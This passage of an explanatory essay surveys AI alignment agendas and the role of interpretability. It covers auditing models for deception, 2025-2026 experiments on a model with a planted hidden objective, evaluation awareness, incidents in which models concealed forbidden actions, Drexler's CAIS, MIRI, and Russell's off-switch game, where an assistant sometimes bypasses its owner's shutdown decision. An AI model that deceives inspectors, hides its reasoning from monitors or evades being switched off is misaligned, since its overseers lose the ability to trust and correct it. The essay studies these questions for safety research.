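All of this requires interpretability to work on very capable systems, and Olah was unusual in believing that it could. He compared a full explanation of a network to turning a compiled program back into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but people could understand it and it would match what the network does. He expected models to become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again as they grew more capable. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the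 capacity to represent concepts clearly. More powerful models have clearer concepts, and Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older, weaker AlexNet. He thought this would continue until roughly human level, after which models would start to use concepts that were clear but alien to people. Hubinger replied that an amplified overseer might still be able to understand those concepts.

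Olah accepted that better understanding would probably also speed up AI progress. He was willing to take that risk because the speedup would tend to come with a benefit. If understanding a model were the best way to improve it, progress would be faster, but researchers would also have a strong reason to understand what they build. If automated trial and error worked better, interpretability would lose one of its benefits but would not speed up progress either.

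### A model that can fool its inspectors

Interpretability might fail in the cases where it is most needed. A model that can behave well only during tests may also be able to mislead people who examine its internals. Olah limited his claims for auditing to systems that aren't actively trying to deceive the tools. Shah likewise doubted that interpretability tools would work on a model that was already deceptive. If they are right, audits would catch the maze robot but miss a deceptive model, which is more dangerous.

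Hubinger replied that the tools might not have to work on such a model, as long as they prevented it from arising. Training changes a network gradually, and the oversight only has to succeed on the models that training passes through. Suppose an overseer can recognise unacceptable tendencies when they first appear, and a model needs at least 1,000 more training steps before it could hide them. Developers who check every 500 steps would always catch them in time. Hubinger suggested basing the overseer on an older version of the model that the developers already trust. If the overseer finds a problem, it can search the saved versions for the point where the problem began, and the developers can resume training from just before it. A binary search of 1,024 saved versions would take ten checks.

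He also put the burden of proof on the model. The overseer stays uncertain unless the model is transparent enough that any unacceptable behaviour would show. An unreadable model therefore fails, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. A deceptive model would have to convince the overseer that it was safe, which is harder than hiding the evidence.

Both replies have problems. A strict overseer might reject every capable model, so the argument still requires that a capable and readable model exists. Prevention also requires developers to notice trouble early, which is difficult in one of Hubinger's hard cases, where a model might be harmless now and become deceptive only after it has more time to think or learns more about its situation. The overseer would have to judge what the model could become as well as what it is now. No one knows how many steps separate the first detectable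 sign from the ability to hide it, and the schedule of checks depends on that number.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Anthropic turned Olah's auditing game into a real experiment, using a model with a hidden objective. Researchers first taught the model about flaws in the reward models that developers use, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model tended to do whatever it believed reward models rated highly, even in ways that training had not directly encouraged. Four teams investigated it without knowing any of this, and three found the objective.

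This is a much harder version of the dog and cat puzzle, and it's encouraging that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. But the successful teams also used ordinary behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show that looking inside the model was necessary. The best tools in the *AuditBench* tests of 2026 didn't look inside the model. The researchers in both studies had planted the behaviours, so neither study tested Hubinger's claim that frequent checks could stop deception from developing.

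Anthropic has also used interpretability to audit Claude Opus 4.6, a model it intended to release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that descriptions of the model's internal activations helped its developers diagnose safety-relevant behaviours. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, even though it had not said so. The researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods. This is the best available support for the fifth step of the argument, because someone reading only the model's answers could not have known that the test was compromised. It is weaker support for treating interpretability as a guarantee, because the findings are case studies that don't show how often the method misses something, and the method's training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions.

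Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, give another example of a model's internals contradicting its behaviour. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that the model scores badly on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined individual neurons in several such models and found that most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. Neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in other models, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

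Olah's larger hope, a complete and readable account of a network, has fared less well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand every part of a network, and calls finding out how models think "a task of overriding importance". But in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now works directly on problems that must be solved to get from current AI to safe AGI, and measures its progress by experiment.

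Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and now favours work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons are close to Christiano's. Developers can monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that this is becoming less reliable because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also caused real incidents, including attacking other people's computer systems and trying to conceal forbidden actions,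 and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

Translating activations into text has proved more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on it in production. Anthropic's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Hubinger's scheme needs an overseer that can withhold approval from any model it can't read, and Anthropic's monitors fall far short of that. They supplement other safeguards, which still have to work when the monitors miss something.

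## Which agendas of these years did without interpretability, and what did they rely on instead?

Some of the people who worried most about AGI in these years did not plan to rely on interpreting trained networks. Eric Drexler expected networks to stay opaque and proposed controlling them from outside. MIRI hoped to replace them with systems that people would understand from the start. Stuart Russell aimed for machines that would accept correction because they were unsure what people wanted.

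### Opaque parts with visible connections

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI doesn't have to be a single agent with its own goals. Companies already sell AI services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text, with limited time and computing power. Building new services is also a task, and once AI systems do it well, the services together can do anything a general agent could. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services.

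Drexler thinks it would be unwise to count on reading these systems, since "Opacity is the norm, and interpretability is the exception." What he wants is functional transparency, which means knowing what each part is for, what information it has and what it exchanges with other parts. He gives several reasons why this is possible even if nobody knows how the parts compute:

- A network can't use information that it never received. Nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.
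- Unrelated skills cost computing power, so strong pressure to do one task efficiently tends to remove them. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers.
- If developers supply an efficient outside tool for some job, a network trained under this pressure will use the tool instead of learning the job itself, and they can see when it does.
- Developers can decide what a system remembers from one task to the next.

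One of his examples is a service for engineering design. If a town used it to design a footbridge, the work would go roughly like this:

1. One component talks to the town's officials and turns their wishes into an informal description.
2. Another turns the description into a formal specification, covering things like span, load and budget, and the officials help to refine it.
3. A third proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification, over and over.
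4. Other services screen the best designs and compare them with competing ones before anyone builds the bridge.

Even if nobody could interpret any of the component networks, the town's engineers could still check the specification, rerun the simulation and ask a rival service to look for faults. They could also watch which other services the design system contacted. A request for soil data would be normal, but one for the bridge inspector's home address would be suspicious. Shah's paperclip company illustrated the same kind of monitoring, which Drexler calls a sort of "mind reading". It examines what passes between the components, so nobody has to interpret their weights.

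By the four measures set out at the start, interpretability has a small supporting role in Drexler's report. About four of its roughly 200 pages cover opacity, and only one paragraph is about looking inside a network. In it, Drexler suggests training a second network to extract a particular kind of information from the first one's internal representations. If that works, the information must be there. He proposes this for monitoring, and only for representations that aren't "adversarially opaque", meaning arranged to hide their content. If the method failed, the controls on inputs, memory, computing power and communication would remain.

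The plan does need the connections between services to stay understandable. If two services train together, they may come to communicate in long lists of numbers that engineers can't understand. Drexler answers that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. This is reassuring for a component trained only on bridge design, but much less so for one trained on most of the internet.

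Critics doubted that developers would keep the services separate. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo argued that the more powerful the services become, the harder it is to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also pointed out that humans, the only general intelligence we know of, are individuals who pursue open-ended goals.

Rohin Shah made a related objection in an email exchange with Drexler. Researchers in computer vision, language processing and robotics had greatly improved their results by replacing systems of separate modules with one network trained end to end, from raw input to final answer. Shah expected the same for most tasks, given enough data and computing power. He thought modular systems might come first, but integrated ones would gradually replace them. Engineers would then find it harder to tell what information a component lacked,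 and Drexler's controls would stop working.

Drexler had tried to answer this in advance by asking what it would mean to train one system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research, which have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. He also thought separate skills generalise better. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, but a separate model of human behaviour could have learned about it from playgrounds. Shah agreed that modular systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but thought this might not be enough to make companies choose them.

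Large language models support the critics on this point. One model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, and it learned most of what it knows in a single training run. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, agrees with much of Drexler's picture but says it missed these general-purpose "foundation models". In his 2023 review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledges that he had expected specialised systems. He says language models undercut his argument about the complexity of general agents "significantly (but not decisively)", and finds it "far from reassuring" that they can readily act out the worst kinds of agent.

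He also maintains that current uses of language models are consistent with what he wrote about opacity. That is fair where the controls limit what a model can reach. A company can still record a model's tool calls, deny it internet access, and have a different model check its work. The argument from missing information has held up less well, because developers now train models on so much text that they can rarely rely on a model not knowing about a subject.

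### Understanding the method before building the system

MIRI, which had earlier wanted overseers to see an AI system's reasons, was more pessimistic about neural networks than Drexler was. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, set out its plans in November 2018 in *2018 update our new research directions*. He predicted that even after major progress in making current systems more robust, an AGI built on similar principles "would still be too opaque to align in practice".

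MIRI's alternative was to find new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", that could replace gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights step by step. It also hoped to identify parts of thinking that people could understand as thinking, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI.

A robot trained to solve mazes might end up seeking green objects instead of exits. An inspector would search the finished network for signs of that goal. MIRI instead wanted a way of producing the robot that would let its builders know in advance where its goal was, and that the search for a good robot hadn't created some other goal elsewhere. One of Soares's sample questions is whether anyone can put a firm limit, with no loopholes, on how much optimizing goes on inside an optimizer. With such a limit, developers could rule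 out a learned optimizer without having to find it.

This required theory, and MIRI thought the basic concepts were confused. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the confusions that arise because a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Standard theory treats an agent more like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and never changed by it.

One of their examples is an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Its program is short and anyone can read it:

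1. Spend some time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*".
2. If the search finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

Given enough time to search for proofs, the agent always takes the $5, although it looks as though it would take the $10. If there were a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

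A programmer could read every line of this agent's code and still predict the wrong choice, which is a good argument that inspecting a system isn't enough without a theory of what its parts do together. Demski and Garrabrant take the puzzle as a sign that people are using the wrong concepts to think about agents, though they don't expect real AI systems to fail in this particular way.

They also give a strong argument for looking inside. Suppose someone wants a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Anyone who could read the code could easily check it. If nobody can, the only evidence is the output. But a one-line program can print 1 for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and then print 0, and a tester who had checked a billion outputs a second since the Big Bang would have seen fewer than 10²⁷.

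In general, being completely sure of a program of length *L* by testing would mean watching it for BB(*L*) steps, where BB(*L*) is the longest that any program of that length runs before printing a 0, among those that ever print one. BB(*L*) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Requiring short programs gives some reassurance, but BB(*L*) rises so steeply with length that it doesn't help much. Requiring fast programs doesn't help enough either, since a slightly longer program can run far longer before printing a 0. These are worst cases, and trained networks may behave much better, but they show that no amount of good behaviour could by itself prove that a program will never print a 0.

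Despite this argument, *Embedded Agency* mentions "transparency" only in a list of four topics and gives it no subsection. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the trouble comes from solving problems by searching through huge numbers of possibilities, and they suggest looking for ways to solve problems by "figuring things out" instead. They close by hoping that theory will make interpretability possible, so that future developers can better understand their systems and "analyze their internal properties".

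The measures therefore give a mixed result for MIRI. Interpretability research on trained networks has no heading, gets almost no space and plays no role in the plan. If that research had failed completely, MIRI would have carried on, since it already assumed such networks were too opaque. But the plan depends entirely on the resulting systems being understandable. Interpretability in Doshi-Velez and Kim's broad sense was central to the 2018 directions, which tried to achieve it by design.

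The new method also had to be good enough to use. Soares wanted it to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but he wasn't trying to match the speed or efficiency of machine learning and didn't expect MIRI's algorithms to classify images anytime soon. MIRI kept most of its results private, partly in case they helped others build more powerful AI, so outsiders couldn't judge how close it was to such a method.

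In December 2020 MIRI announced that its research toward a replacement for gradient descent had largely failed and that it was reconsidering its strategy. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, returned to the opacity of neural networks in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, because engineers understand the training process but not the system it produces. By then MIRI was no longer proposing to replace gradient descent, and Soares and Yudkowsky called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

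### A machine that doesn't know what people want

In *Human Compatible* (October 2019), Russell blames the danger on the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine treats it as certain. Such a machine has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't achieve its objective when it is off. Russell proposes three principles instead: the machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour.

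The book illustrates the effect with an AI assistant that is deciding whether to book its owner into an expensive hotel. The assistant doesn't know how much she would like this. As far as it can tell, the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. It has three options.

| Option | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Book the hotel without asking | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
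| Propose the booking and let her decide | 18 |

The third figure depends on the owner knowing what she wants. There is a 60% chance that she wants the booking, and it is then worth 30 on average, which gives 0.6 × 30 = 18. The other 40% of the time, she switches the assistant off, and the result is 0 instead of a loss. The assistant aims for what is best for her, so it leaves the off switch under her control.

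Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) had proved the general result in *The Off-Switch Game*. If the person decides rationally, proposing an action and waiting for her decision is never worse for the machine than its other options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The machine must also treat her decision as evidence about her preferences. If it treated being switched off as bad luck, it would have no positive reason to wait.

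The result weakens if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the hotel guest presses the wrong button some of the time, however much is at stake. If she chooses correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 8 = 12.8, and the assistant still asks. If she is right only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 7.6, and the assistant books the hotel without asking. The change comes at about 69%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people err mostly when little is at stake, but they find the same trade-off. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. A very capable AI might come to see adults as similarly unreliable.

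The other weak point is that the assistant may be confident and wrong. If it believed that the booking was worth between 5 and 15 to its owner, it would gain nothing by asking her, and any chance that she would make a mistake would be a reason not to ask. If the hotel were really worth −40 to her, the assistant would still book it without asking, and the off switch would fail.

None of the book's ten chapters is about interpretability, and none of its three principles requires anyone to look inside the machine. People learn what the machine intends because it tells them, and they correct it by responding. The mathematics doesn't depend on interpretability either, since the theorem would hold for a machine whose workings nobody understood, provided that it had the right aim and the right uncertainty.

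Applying the theorem to a real system is harder, because someone has to know that the system meets the theorem's assumptions. An engineer can look up the uncertainty in a purpose-built program, where it is a list of probabilities, but a neural network has no labelled place for it. Training could produce a network that defers for some other reason, such as having learned that trainers reward deference, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The developers could look for the machine's aim and its uncertainty in the network, which would make interpretability core after all, or they could build the system in a way that guarantees them, which is closer to Russell's preference. He calls his goal "provably beneficial" AI, and in 2024 he and many other researchers published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which relies on mathematical specifications and proofs.

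The game also assumes that the machine proposes its real plan and then carries it out "as promised". This raises the problem of informed oversight, except that the overseer uses an off switch instead of giving a rating. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that people will typically have some chance to observe the machine and make a "somewhat informed choice". They leave for later work the case where the person is unsure what the machine plans to do.

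Russell has since worked on a version in which each side knows things that the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, found that in this version an AI with exactly the aim Russell wanted sometimes avoids being switched off, even when the person is perfectly rational.

For example, suppose an assistant can install a software update that is worth 2 to the computer's owner, or −10 if the update is untested and her computer holds irreplaceable files. Only the assistant knows whether the update is tested, only she knows whether she has such files, and each has a 50% chance. If the assistant always asks, an owner with irreplaceable files will refuse, because the update is worth −4 to her on average. The expected value of this policy is 1. If the assistant installs tested updates without asking and asks only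 about untested ones, the expected value is 1.5. The assistant therefore serves her best by bypassing her half the time, but she would find it hard to tell this assistant from one that ignored her for worse reasons.

If she could see what the assistant knew, it could ask every time and she would still get 1.5. Interpretability could show her this, but an honest message saying that the update is tested would work just as well. So Russell's approach can need interpretability when a machine knows more than its user and nobody can be sure that its reports are honest, which is likely with an AGI. But Garber and colleagues found that allowing limited communication can make the AI defer less often, because it makes possible better joint strategies in which the AI sometimes acts alone. A partial view of what a system knows might therefore make it more useful to its owner but also harder for her to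 switch off.
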